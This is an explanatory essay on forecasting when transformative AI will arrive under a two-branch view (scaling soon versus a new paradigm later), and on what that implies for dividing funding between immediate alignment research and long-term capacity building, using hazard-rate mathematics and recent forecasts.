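# Two-branch AI timelines and the split between immediate safety work and capacity building

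## The allocation question and the ideas it rests on

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes civilisation dramatically, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. Nobody knows when it will arrive, so people in AI safety, the field that tries to keep such systems from doing great harm, have to plan under uncertainty. Some of them hold a two-branch view, in which either current methods, with more computing power and ordinary refinements, produce transformative AI within a few years, or those methods stall and a fundamentally new approach takes decades to arrive. The two branches call for different work now, and the allocation question is how to divide money and people between the two kinds of work.

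A funder with $10 million to give away might think transformative AI is 40% likely within five years and otherwise decades off. One team of applicants wants to use the models that companies run today for alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Another wants to train students who will be useful in about ten years. If transformative AI comes in year four, the students will be too late. If it comes in 2060, the alignment team may have spent its grant studying a kind of system that nobody builds any more, while the students will have had a whole career to work on the right kind.

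Real funders face this choice. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, expected to grant around $1 billion in 2026 across AI and biosecurity, according to its job advertisement *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*. It has one team for projects that matter most if transformative AI is near, and another for strengthening research fields and bringing in new people. The imaginary funder's 40% is also ordinary among current forecasts. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5 in *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave a much higher estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), with a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The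 two forecasts concern somewhat different events, but the second covers little more than a year and Ord's covers five, so the gap between them is wider than it looks from the percentages.

### The terms

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which transformative AI arrives. People often use the word for a single year, which leaves out how uncertain the date is. In Wiblin's podcast interview, recorded in July 2026, Ord gave 2038 as his median, the year by which he thinks arrival is as likely as not. He also said he could not rule out arrival within nine months. Both remarks describe the same timeline, and someone who planned around the median alone would be unprepared for an early arrival.

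Direct work, such as testing whether a current model deceives its users, lowers the risk from AI systems that companies will build soon. Capacity building increases what people can do later. It includes training researchers, founding fields and organisations, and investing money to spend in another decade. Funders sometimes use the term more narrowly. In Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, it covers bringing new people into the field, supporting those already there and contributing to public discussion. Coefficient Giving's past capacity-building grants include online courses from BlueDot and research training from MATS in Berkeley.

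The two kinds of work overlap. Coefficient Giving is unlikely to fund an academic lab's research in general through its capacity programme, but it may fund a mentorship scheme that the same lab hosts, and it expects many grants to serve both purposes. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that direct work aimed at the early arrival of AI also builds a research community, which could turn to other problems if AI comes later than expected.

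The remaining terms come from economics. Effort has diminishing returns when each further unit achieves less than the one before. The first million dollars for alignment research goes to the most promising team, and the tenth goes to a team the funder would have turned down if it had less money. Marginal value is what the next unit achieves, given what people have already spent, so it can be close to zero even in a field that is very valuable as a whole.

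Suppose a funder has $10 million to divide between alignment research and training, and scores each million by how much risk it removes, after allowing for the chance that the work comes too late. In this invented example, the first million for research scores 10, the second 9, and so on. The first million for training scores 8, the second 7, and so on. The funder gives each million in turn to whichever side scores higher, and ends with $6 million on research and $4 million on training. The last million on each side scores 5 and the next would score 4, so moving a million from one side to the other would lower the total. This split scores 71 points, against 55 for putting everything into research.

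A best allocation that gives something to both sides, like this one, is called an interior solution, and one that gives everything to one side is a corner solution. If the first million for training scored only half a point, research would get the whole budget, because even its tenth million scores 1. Macmillan's microeconomics textbook gives an everyday example of a corner solution, in which a shopper with $240 can choose between mystery novels at $20 and speakers at $120, and is happiest with two speakers and no novels.

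### Ord's five considerations

The modern discussion starts with Ord's July 2014 essay, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. An existential risk threatens human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Work to reduce these risks will probably span decades, and Ord asked which parts people should do early and which late. He found one strong reason to wait and four to start soon, though the four apply to different kinds of work.

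Other things equal, the reason for waiting is nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see its form, its likelihood and the best way to deal with it. Ord imagined someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. It might then turn out that AI was not the largest risk, or that she had not worked on the critical part of it. Mainstream AI researchers might have done the same work anyway, or regulation might have mattered more than technical research. She could not have known this, but by working so early she left herself needlessly exposed to bad luck.

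Course setting means checking whether an effort is heading in the right direction and redirecting it if not. Ord's example is a movement that builds up specialists in one risk when it needs generalists. This work is worth more the earlier it happens, because each year on the wrong course wastes more effort.

Self-improvement also belongs early, because that leaves more time to use the gains, just as people go to university at the start of a career so they have longer to use what they learn. Ord counted only gains that last and need little upkeep, such as better time management or political influence. Organisations can improve themselves too, and he singled out anything that makes an organisation or movement less likely to collapse.

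Growth means using labour now to get more labour later, and it gives the largest numbers in the essay. Money in a bank or the stock market might earn a few per cent a year after inflation, and so buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Movement building, persuading other people to give time or money to the cause, can increase the labour available by more than 10% a year, because some recruits recruit others. Ord thought an early hour of it could well produce a hundred hours later. This favours early work, but growth slows once a movement has reached the people who are easy to interest, and a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or fall apart.

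Serial depth is the number of stages that people must finish one after another. Builders cannot put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth, and deep research may have the same structure. If it does, some of it has to start early, because adding many researchers in the last few years would not make up for a late start. Ord was least sure of this consideration. The business examples he knew suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most, which is a weak reason to begin decades ahead.

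From these, Ord concluded that meta-level work, which improves or enlarges later work, should come first. This work consists of course setting, self-improvement and growth. Object-level work, which tackles a specific risk directly, should mostly come later, with enough time left for its serial stages. Money, influence and committed supporters also suit the early period because nearsightedness affects them little, since people can direct them to whatever problem proves important. Ord suggested that the best career advice might therefore change over the decades, from movement building and course setting, to gathering flexible resources, to specialist technical work.

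Ord thought getting the order right mattered a great deal. He judged it plausible that specific research done now could have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and that labour spent on growth or on a better direction could produce ten times as much value. He offered no data or model to support these judgements, and he called for quantitative work.

He still wanted object-level research to continue. Some of it would show whether a risk was credible and which parts deserved attention. Some would give the subject enough academic standing to draw in mainstream researchers. It would also give the movement concrete results, without which it would struggle to raise money or keep its members. But he valued this early research mainly for its contribution to course setting, self-improvement and growth, and treated any direct reduction in risk as secondary. That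 ranking depends on having decades to spare more than any other part of his argument does.

### Why a real chance of early arrival disturbs the order

Ord took his dates from a survey of 174 experts. Their median estimate for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and the median among a subgroup of leading AI researchers was 2050. He concluded that most of the risk from AI lay about 25 to 35 years ahead. This inference relies heavily on the middle of the distribution. An expert who names 2040 as the even-odds date may also think 2025 quite possible, and a plan that saves object-level work for the 2030s would not prepare for that possibility.

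A reader raised the problem within two days, in the online forum discussion under *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. Suppose AI might arrive in 10 years or in 50, and most safety research will happen after year 20. Then a researcher who starts now makes up a far larger share of the total effort if AI comes in 10 years than if it comes in 50, which is a reason to start now. The following year, Cotton-Barratt (2015) developed this into a formal reply to Ord in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, arguing that only people working today can do anything about early risks.

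The imaginary funder's 40% shows the difficulty. At 20% a year, a movement takes about 25 years to grow a hundredfold, and in five years it grows only by a factor of two and a half. In the early branch, then, most of the advantage that Ord found in movement building never appears, and neither does the later period in which the larger movement was going to do its object-level work. Nearsightedness also matters less. Someone who studies current models to make their near successors safe is much less likely to have picked the wrong kind of system than a researcher in 2014 thinking about 2045.

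Still, a 40% chance of being too late removes only 40% of a slow project's expected value. If training pays off in ten years and transformative AI is decades away in the late branch, the funder's trainees have a 60% chance of being ready in time. If Ord's tenfold gain from early growth also holds in that branch, training would keep an expected multiplier of six. Ord used the same arithmetic in 2026 when considering whether to write another book. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and with a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI comes first, Ord estimated that the project kept 80% of its value.

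But direct work also has a multiplier. Ord expects AI safety and governance to be more neglected now than they will be later, which makes each unit of direct work more valuable today, and he thinks this effect sometimes outweighs the risk of a slow project finishing too late. Weighing the two, he guessed that a person whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time. He no longer offers a general order, as he did in 2014, and the answer now depends on the options a person has.

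It is still unclear whether the old order was right even for its own decade. In January 2026 Toby Tremlett, who curates posts on the forum where the 2014 discussion took place, brought the essay back and asked readers whether the movement should have invested more in community growth at the expense of research. Two of the three people who answered in writing leaned towards more growth, but that is too small a sample to support a conclusion.

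### The two candidate answers

One answer is to split the budget between alignment research and training, on the view that each covers a case the other misses. *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, a short overview on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, argues that the best strategy for a whole community is probably a mixture of work aimed at different dates. The split need not match the probabilities. A funder who thinks early arrival is 40% likely might put 70% of the money into alignment research, or 10%, depending on what the next dollar would achieve in each area.

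The other answer is to put everything on one side. A funder who gives the whole $10 million to alignment research reasons that help is scarce in the early branch and that waiting is fatal there. A funder who also puts 40% on the early branch but gives everything to training reasons that the late branch is likelier and that capacity has decades to grow in it. Both can accept that the neglected branch is possible, as long as they believe the last dollar on their chosen side does more good than the first dollar on the other would.

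The funder's belief about dates is not enough to choose between these answers. If the funder learned that another donor had already paid for the best alignment research, it could switch from splitting its money to putting it all into one option, even with the 40% unchanged.

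## What a two-branch timeline belief says and how it changes as years pass

Each year without transformative AI is some evidence that current methods are not enough to build it, so the funder will have to revise the 40% even if nobody publishes anything new. The size of the revision depends on how the funder initially spread the probability over dates.

### The mixture formula

Call the early case the scaling branch and the late case the new-paradigm branch. Let w be the probability that the scaling branch is true, which leaves 1 − w for the new-paradigm branch. Each branch has its own timeline. If the scaling branch is true, the chance of arrival per year at date t is f₁(t), and if the new-paradigm branch is true it is f₂(t). The funder's overall timeline is

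f(t) = w·f₁(t) + (1 − w)·f₂(t)

Statisticians call a weighted sum like this a mixture. Adding up the probability that lies after date t gives the survival curve, which is the probability that transformative AI has not arrived by then. It has the same form:

S(t) = w·S₁(t) + (1 − w)·S₂(t)

The hazard rate is the chance of arrival in a given year if transformative AI has not arrived before, so h(t) = f(t)/S(t). Within each branch, likewise, f₁ = h₁·S₁ and f₂ = h₂·S₂. Putting these into the mixture and dividing by S(t) gives

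h(t) = π(t)·h₁(t) + (1 − π(t))·h₂(t), where π(t) = w·S₁(t)/S(t)

The overall hazard is therefore a weighted average of the two branches' hazards, but the weight on the scaling branch, π(t), changes with time. It equals w today, and later it is the probability that the scaling branch is true, given that transformative AI has not come by date t. A funder who still used w in 2032 would ignore the evidence from five years without transformative AI. *The LR2 Lifetime Distribution* (2026), a statistics paper, gives the same formula, with a reminder that these weights differ from the original ones.

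The formula implies that the yearly chance a forecaster gives to transformative AI can fall without any slowdown in AI research. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) illustrates the same effect with people released from prison. Suppose 80% of them have a 6% chance of reoffending each year and the other 20% have a 1% chance. The rate for the whole group starts at 5% and drifts down towards 1%, although no individual's risk changes, because the high-risk people tend to reoffend sooner and drop out of the count.

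A mixture also assumes that only one branch is true. Someone might think instead that scaling and the search for a new paradigm will both eventually succeed, and that transformative AI will come from whichever succeeds first. Engineers who study machine failures distinguish these cases. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) uses "mixture" to mean that each hard disk belongs to one of several groups with different lifetimes, and "competing risks" to mean that every disk faces several causes of failure at once. In a mixture, the overall survival probability is a weighted average across the groups, whereas under competing risks it is the product across the causes, if they are independent.

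A mixture of two timelines can give a very different forecast from a race between them. Suppose the scaling timeline has 80% of its probability before the end of 2031 and the new-paradigm timeline has 10%. An equally weighted mixture gives a 45% chance of arrival by then. If the two are independent and arrival comes from whichever succeeds first, the chance is 1 − 0.2 × 0.9, or 82%. A forecaster who says "Scaling might work, and so might something new" could mean either, so it is worth asking which.

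### One peak or two

The curve for a two-branch belief need not have two separate peaks, although people often call such a belief bimodal, which means that it does. *Is Human Height Bimodal?*, by Schilling, Watkins and Watkins, works out when a mixture of two normal curves has two peaks. If the curves have equal weight and equal spread, their means must lie more than two standard deviations apart. Men's and women's average heights are too close together to meet this condition, although textbooks often use them as an example of a two-peaked distribution.

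In an invented timeline, the scaling branch is centred on 2030 and the new-paradigm branch on 2045. If each has a standard deviation of five years, the 15-year gap is wide enough to give the combined curve two peaks. If each has a standard deviation of eight years, the curve has a single broad hump, and nobody would guess from its shape that it combines two branches. Real branches are unlikely to have equal spread, since "a new idea arrives at some point" is much vaguer than "current methods get there soon". If f₂, the new-paradigm branch, is highest today and falls slowly for a century, the mixture has no peak after the scaling branch's, because both parts are falling from then on.

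The result has an early peak and a long tail, as do most published forecasts. In an early 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord gave a median of 2038, with a 10% chance of arrival within three years and a 10% chance of a wait of more than a century. He also discussed a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As of early 2026, Kokotajlo's curve peaked in 2028, but he put only a 27% chance on arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

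Ord recommends a broad timeline of this kind to everyone, partly because informed people disagree so much. He suggests that a mixture of the 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, who each estimated when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, would be a reasonable choice. The weights in that mixture reflect trust in each forecaster rather than the probability that scaling works, so one cannot infer the reasoning behind a timeline from the shape of its curve.

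The curve does show whether someone believes in a real gap, because they would expect the hazard to drop close to zero once the scaling window has closed and to stay there for years. Ord broke Kokotajlo's forecast down by US presidential term, with 28% on the current term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that and 24% on everything later. Dividing each figure by the probability still left at the start of the term gives the hazard for that term, which works out to roughly 10% a year until January 2029, 15% a year over the following term and 10% a year over the term after that. Kokotajlo's hazard rises and then falls, as it would in many mixtures, but in the mid-2030s it is still about as high as it was at the start.

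### What a year without arrival teaches

In the same illustrative example, w = 0.5, and the chance of transformative AI by the end of 2031 is 80% if the scaling branch is true and 10% if the new-paradigm branch is true. The chances of no transformative AI by then are therefore 20% and 90%. If 2031 ends without it, multiplying each of these chances by its branch's starting weight gives 0.10 and 0.45, which add up to 0.55. After five years without transformative AI, the weight on scaling would fall from 50% to 0.10/0.55, or about 18%.

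The size of this update depends on how definite the scaling branch was. If only half of its probability lay before the end of 2031, the weight would fall to 36% instead. Someone who never wrote down f₁ could extend the window each year and keep the weight at 50% indefinitely.

The danger in the coming year can rise even as confidence in scaling falls. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) shows why, using a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers. If it is in the desk, each drawer is equally likely. After four empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk has dropped from 80% to 67%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 17% because there are fewer drawers left where it could be. After seven empty drawers, both chances are 33%.

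The scaling branch behaves the same way while its window is open. The table spreads the 80% and the 10% evenly over the five years from 2027 to 2031. It then spreads the rest of the scaling branch evenly over the next five years and keeps the new-paradigm branch at its earlier pace.

| Year | Weight on scaling at the start of the year | Chance of arrival during the year, if none before |
|---|---|---|
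| 2027 | 50% | 9% |
| 2028 | 46% | 10% |
| 2029 | 41% | 11% |
| 2030 | 36% | 12% |
| 2031 | 28% | 14% |
| 2032 | 18% | 5% |

At the start of 2031, this forecaster gives scaling little more than a one in four chance of being right, yet considers 2031 the most dangerous year so far. The estimated yearly danger doesn't drop until 2032, so a funder who followed only the weight on scaling would have relaxed too early.

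Other models of waiting do not have this rise. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains a framework by Tom Davidson that treats each calendar year as an attempt to build artificial general intelligence, with the same unknown chance of success each time. The framework generalises Laplace's rule of succession, which in its simplest form puts the chance of success after n straight failures at 1/(n + 2), or one in seven after five failures and one in twelve after ten. The chance falls because each failure is evidence that the task is harder than it seemed, and without a deadline nothing raises it again. If several years pass without success, whether the next few look more or less dangerous therefore depends on whether the forecaster thinks scaling has something like a deadline.

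The passing of time is also only one source of evidence. If people learned nothing except that transformative AI had not arrived yet, their medians could only move later, but Kokotajlo's has moved in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives his median as around 2070 in 2018, 2027 by the end of 2022, and December 2030 in January 2026. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reports that by April his median had moved about a year and a half earlier, mainly because AI systems were getting better at long programming tasks faster than the group had expected.

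The early-2026 curve is now well out of date. Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, estimated 35–65% before 2028. Their biggest single reason was a report in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Unless developers deliberately slow down, the forecasters also expect an AI in 2027 that a company would rather rely on than the best human researchers. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worried that some people were overreacting. Mowshowitz called it a bad plan to count on having time beyond 2027, or to count on 2027 without a fallback.

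Evidence about progress changes the odds in the same way as the passing of time. Suppose that at the end of 2031 transformative AI has not arrived, but AI systems do most of the work in AI research, and that much automation is three times as likely if the scaling branch is true. The odds on scaling then triple from 0.10:0.45 to 0.30:0.45, and its weight rises from 18% back to 40%. The funder's belief in 2032 will depend at least as much on what AI systems can do that year as on the date.

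### What the gap does to slow projects

Slow work depends on the survival curve, S, which gives the probability that transformative AI has not arrived by a given date. If a project is worthless unless it finishes before transformative AI arrives, its expected value is its payoff multiplied by S at the date it finishes. Ord's five-year book project therefore kept 80% of its value. After *The Precipice*, he had thought there was no time for another book, but he now thinks he overrated that argument. The new book would keep 60% of its value on the imaginary funder's timeline. On the November estimates of Lifland and colleagues, which use a somewhat different threshold, it would keep at most 65% at one end of their range and at most 35% at the other.

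The gap between the two branches matters when choosing between slow projects of different lengths. Suppose 40% of the probability falls before year 5, only 5% falls between years 5 and 15, and the rest comes later. A five-year project then has a 60% chance of finishing in time, and a 15-year project has a 55% chance. Because the ten extra years lower the chance by only five percentage points, the longer project is the better choice if its payoff is more than 0.60/0.55, or about 1.09, times that of the shorter one.

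If the 40% chance over the next five years instead comes from the same hazard every year, that annual hazard is 9.7%. The five-year project still has a 60% chance. The 15-year project has to get through three such periods, so its chance is 0.6³, or about 22%, and it needs 2.8 times the payoff of the five-year project to be worth as much. The two funders agree about the next five years, but they would give different answers to someone who wanted to found a research field.

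Ord's own timeline falls between these cases. He put 80% of his probability after year 5 and 50% after 2038, which was year 12. A 12-year project therefore needs 1.6 times the benefit of a five-year one to be equally worthwhile. That ratio is at most 1.09 with the gap and about 2.0 with the constant hazard.

Medium-length projects benefit much less from a gap. If the early 40% is spread evenly over the five years, a two-year project has an 84% chance of finishing in time, and a five-year project needs 1.4 times the two-year project's payoff to compete. Going from two years to five therefore reduces the chance of finishing in time more than going from five to fifteen. Someone with a two-branch belief has good reason to finish quickly or to take all the time a project needs, because shortening a 15-year plan to five years brings little benefit.

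The gap also changes what people can do if transformative AI has not arrived by year 5. A ten-year project begun then has a 92% chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives, because only 5 of the remaining 60 percentage points of probability fall within those ten years. Under the constant hazard, the chance is 36%. Someone who believes in the gap can therefore expect a long period in which to build if the scaling window closes without transformative AI.

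All these ratios count only the chance of finishing in time. They leave out leverage, which is how much good a unit of effort does if a given timeline is correct. Ord treats leverage separately, and it could easily outweigh a factor of 1.09. If an hour of safety work does three times as much good when transformative AI comes soon, a funder might still prefer quick projects.

The ratios are also sensitive to how much probability falls in the gap between years 5 and 15. Moving 15 points there from the distant future brings the gap's total to 20% and raises the required payoff from 1.09 to 1.5 times. At 30%, the required payoff is 2 times. A funder who cites the gap as a reason to back 15-year projects needs grounds for thinking both that scaling might fail and that transformative AI is unlikely in those middle years.

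## Whether the two branches and the gap between them are real

People usually expect a gap for economic reasons. AI companies are increasing their computing power, spending and research staff at rates they cannot keep up for long. If this growth is what makes the early arrival of advanced AI plausible, the chance of it arriving in any given year should fall once growth slows, and if it has not arrived by then, it may take a long time.

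### The limited-inputs argument

Three writers have made this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they roughly mean AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Each makes a weaker claim than the slogan "this decade or bust" suggests. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the slogan as a heading in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, but wrote under it that if AGI did not come in the next five to ten years, "it might be a long way out". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel repeated the slogan in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) and immediately added, "Not really bust, more like lower marginal probability per year". Benjamin Todd, in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (2025, updated October 2026), expects either AGI by around 2030 or a significant slowdown, which he says would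 be gradual.

Aschenbrenner came to this view by changing what he was uncertain about. He had once thought it unreasonable to favour the present decade, since nobody knew what AGI would take, and so he had spread his probability thinly over many years. He then decided to spread it over amounts of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute has a chance λ of being the one that produces AGI, and effective compute goes through r(t) tenfold increases a year. The hazard is then roughly

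h(t) = λ·r(t)

A forecaster who doesn't know which increase will be enough should still expect the most danger when the increases come fastest. Aschenbrenner estimated about five increases in four years and more than ten over the decade. Moore's law, the long-run improvement in ordinary chips, gave at most one and a half per decade. He thought much of the present pace comes from gains that companies can make only once. Spending on a single computing cluster might reach $100 billion or even $1 trillion, but after that it could grow little faster than the economy, at about 2% a year. Designers can specialise chips for AI only once. Algorithms would also improve more slowly after researchers had found the easy improvements and most of the available talent already worked on AI, though he was least sure of this.

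Todd gives figures for the limits on chips, electricity and staff. AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading ones, so after one more doubling their number can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories. Those factories need lithography machines from a single supplier, ASML, which from 2029 might be able to support only 20% annual growth in world chip production. With chips becoming 30% more efficient each year, computing power for training AI would then grow by about 50% a year, compared with three to five times a year recently. AI chips could use 4% of US electricity by 2028, so another tenfold expansion would need 40%. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and the field cannot repeat that tenfold growth many times before it runs out of qualified people. If growth in computing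 power and staff both slow dramatically, Todd thinks two years' worth of progress might take five to seven years.

On the formula above, Todd's slowdown would cut the hazard to roughly a third, from about 10% a year to 3% or 4%. In the earlier funding example with a gap, it fell to under 1%. With the slowdown, a 15-year project would need 1.3 to 1.5 times the payoff of a five-year one, compared with 1.09 times with the gap and 2.8 times with a constant hazard. To get a real gap, a forecaster also has to lose most of their confidence in current methods at about the same time as the slowdown.

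Todd's own forecast has no gap between the two branches. He gives very rough odds of 40% for a fast scenario in the next few years, 30% for a medium one before 2036 and 30% for everything else. If the fast scenario runs to the end of 2029, these odds imply a hazard of about 15% a year until then and 11% a year from 2030 to 2035. He warns that his figures can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day, but even a drop that large would leave the medium scenario at 5%. Patel wrote that the yearly probability "craters" after 2030, yet he also called AGI timelines lognormal, and a lognormal curve has one peak and a long tail. He gave even odds of AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does by 2032, two years after the drop is supposed to begin.

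The size of the slowdown also depends on which input matters most. Patel attributed the previous decade's progress to training compute, which grew more than fourfold a year. Todd adds that better algorithms make the same compute go about three times further each year, so effective compute has grown about twelvefold a year. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms supply more than two fifths of that growth. A limit on the size of training runs would not directly stop algorithmic progress, but it would slow it, because researchers need compute to run experiments. The argument for a slowdown therefore depends a good deal on algorithms, which Aschenbrenner thought were the hardest part to predict.

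### Whether delays would fill the gap

The most direct attack on the gap comes from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written debate with the AI safety researcher Abram Demski. Demski had put the chance of superintelligence, meaning AI that can do almost anything better than people can, at 50% or 60% by about 2030, and he expected the yearly chance to fall sharply after that. Benson-Tilsen's figure for 2030 was about 1%.

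Benson-Tilsen asked why Demski put so little probability between the two branches. Current methods might need a small adjustment, several larger ones or a substantial new idea, and each would take a different length of time. A company might need longer than it planned to build up its resources or to point them at the right problem. A new insight might take years to implement and then suggest others, each followed by a burst of improvement. Adding up these possibilities gives a hazard that declines smoothly. Benson-Tilsen allowed one exception, for someone who has a specific method in mind and believes that if it fails, nothing like it will work. But in Benson-Tilsen's experience, nobody had been able to describe such a method for AGI when questioned.

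Demski replied that he expected a cutoff because money and talent would run short, whatever method was used. A lack of striking results by 2030 would also be evidence against deep learning, the training of large neural networks that current AI depends on, so both causes would lower the chance.

The first part of this reply is sound, but delays also spread out the effect of an economic slowdown, because nobody knows exactly when it will start. Suppose the slowdown cuts the hazard from 10% a year to 3.3%, and is equally likely to begin in any year from 2029 to 2033. The forecaster's overall hazard then falls gradually from 10% in 2028 to about 3% in 2033, by a little over one percentage point a year. A funder planning a ten-year project could not treat the early 2030s as safe.

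The second part fits badly with Demski's own case for early arrival. He did not think scaling alone would be enough, and would have given superintelligence no more than a 10% chance by July 2030 if training runs grew 568-fold by then and nothing else changed. Most of his probability depended on companies changing their methods when an old one stalls, which he thought they had already done twice. In 2022 OpenAI took a model that had learned to predict text and trained it further on human ratings, which produced ChatGPT. In 2024 it trained models to reason by rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer can check. Each change raised the limit on what models could learn. A model that only imitates human writing cannot go far beyond what people write, and one trained on ratings cannot go far beyond what people can judge, but a computer can check answers that no person could have produced.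 Todd counts a new source of progress every one or two years, and a more fundamental advance about every ten years.

Companies that switch methods this readily would have plenty of similar ones to try if one failed in 2030, so Benson-Tilsen's exception wouldn't apply. Their readiness to switch makes early arrival plausible, but it also shortens the wait after a failure. Someone who relies on it in the scaling branch and still expects decades of waiting in the new-paradigm branch has to explain why companies would stop finding new methods. Slower growth in computing power would limit the experiments that new methods need, but that is only part of an explanation.

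Another participant gave a looser argument for two peaks, asking how likely it is that AGI is only two insights away rather than many. The present boom has unusual amounts of money and hardware, and models already help researchers, so they might find two insights quickly. If they don't, several more steps probably remain. Even this participant did not think that failure by 2030 should move the median to 2075. Benson-Tilsen said that nobody could estimate how many insights are missing. If that is right, uncertainty about the number spreads the probability out again.

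By the end of the debate, Demski had lowered his estimate to about 30% by 2030. Companies had changed methods about once every two years, so he expected only one or two more changes before AI assistants sped up the research.

Benson-Tilsen's position also has a weakness, which has become clearer since 2025, when both debaters accepted that models did poorly on truly novel tasks. Demski had found that when he asked a model to prove a new theorem, the proof typically looked plausible but contained a basic logical error. 80,000 Hours reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's best internal model solved over 100 open problems, and that in October AI solved hundreds of the most important problems in mathematics, many of them decades old. Epoch AI keeps a separate list of 50 unsolved research problems whose solutions a computer program can check, and by September AI had solved six of them.

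So the premise is now false for mathematics, which weakens one step of Benson-Tilsen's main argument. The argument is that general intelligence probably needs several algorithmic ideas, that there is no strong evidence that researchers have most of them, and that forecasters should therefore spread their probability over a long period. The solved problems are evidence against the second claim.

A narrower version still holds. Benson-Tilsen predicted that within the next few years models probably would not invent many interesting mathematical concepts of their own, do insightful science unaided, or match the models of the time when trained on 300 times less data. Solving famous problems comes close to doing the first two but has little bearing on the third, and a count of solved problems doesn't measure how many new concepts the solutions contain. Todd reports that the models that solved one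 of the Millennium problems, seven famous questions with a $1 million prize each, appear to have done the equivalent of a thousand years of human thinking. The solution is superb mathematics, but it isn't evidence that models learn as efficiently as people.

Mathematics is also unusually easy to train AI for, because a computer can check the answers. Even in the strongest case Todd gives against AGI by 2030, AI becomes superhuman at clearly defined tasks. The doubt is about whether it can do long, messy work that depends on a lot of context and has no quick test of success.

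One reader of the 2025 debate thought models' trouble acting in the world was a worse weakness than their lack of creativity, because they could not finish a Pokémon game without special help. The reader promised to reconsider if models could do realistic software tasks that take people 8 to 16 hours. According to 80,000 Hours, by September 2026 the best models could do tasks of more than 16 hours on METR's tests about half the time, and Claude Fable 5 had finished *Pokémon FireRed* using only what it saw on the screen. At 80% reliability, though, the models managed only three-hour tasks. These results justify giving the scaling branch more weight than the same arguments did in 2025. The remaining arguments for a new paradigm are mostly about reliability and work that is hard to grade.

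### How long a new paradigm would take

Even if current methods fail, the new-paradigm branch's assumption that AGI is decades away needs its own defence. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, questioned this assumption in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He granted for the sake of argument that language models can never become AGI, and asked how soon someone might find a replacement.

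Alexander used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a wait will probably last about as long again as it already has. Researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, nine years ago, so he expected the next advance of that size in about nine more. Modern deep learning began around 2010, so he expected the next advance of that size in about sixteen years. He gave a 25% chance of an advance as big as the transformer within three years, and the same chance of one as big as deep learning within five.

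His figures fit a simple formula. If n years have passed since the last such advance, the chance of waiting more than t further years is

P(wait > t) = n/(n + t)

The median wait is then n years, with a 25% chance that it is n/3 years or less. But the same formula gives a 31% chance that the next transformer-sized advance takes more than 20 years, and a 44% chance that one the size of deep learning does. So a wait of decades is quite possible on Alexander's own method, though not typical.

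The formula also puts the new-paradigm branch's highest hazard in the first year, at 10% for a transformer-sized advance and 6% for one the size of deep learning. About a quarter of the branch's probability falls between years 5 and 15. A funder who gave this branch a weight of 60% would put around 15 percentage points on that period, three times as many as in the example with a gap.

The result depends heavily on how basic the missing idea is. Alexander expects AGI to use neural networks, because the human brain is one, and thinks it will probably use deep learning too. If the missing idea were as basic as neural networks, which date from the 1950s, Lindy's law would give a median wait of about 70 years. Alexander also treats a single advance as enough, whereas Benson-Tilsen expects AGI to need several. But Alexander regards Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait, since there are far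 more AI researchers than before and AI will soon help them. He does not expect a long delay after the discovery either. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and they already have the hardware to test the next idea at full size.

Alexander's boldest claim is that a stall would last only a few months, while companies tried out proposals they already had. This has some historical support, since deep learning, according to Todd, combined ideas from the 1970s and 1980s with much more data and computing power. If another old idea only needed better hardware, someone could test it quickly now. But Alexander names no proposal that looks likely to work, so "a few months" is a guess about how good the existing proposals are.

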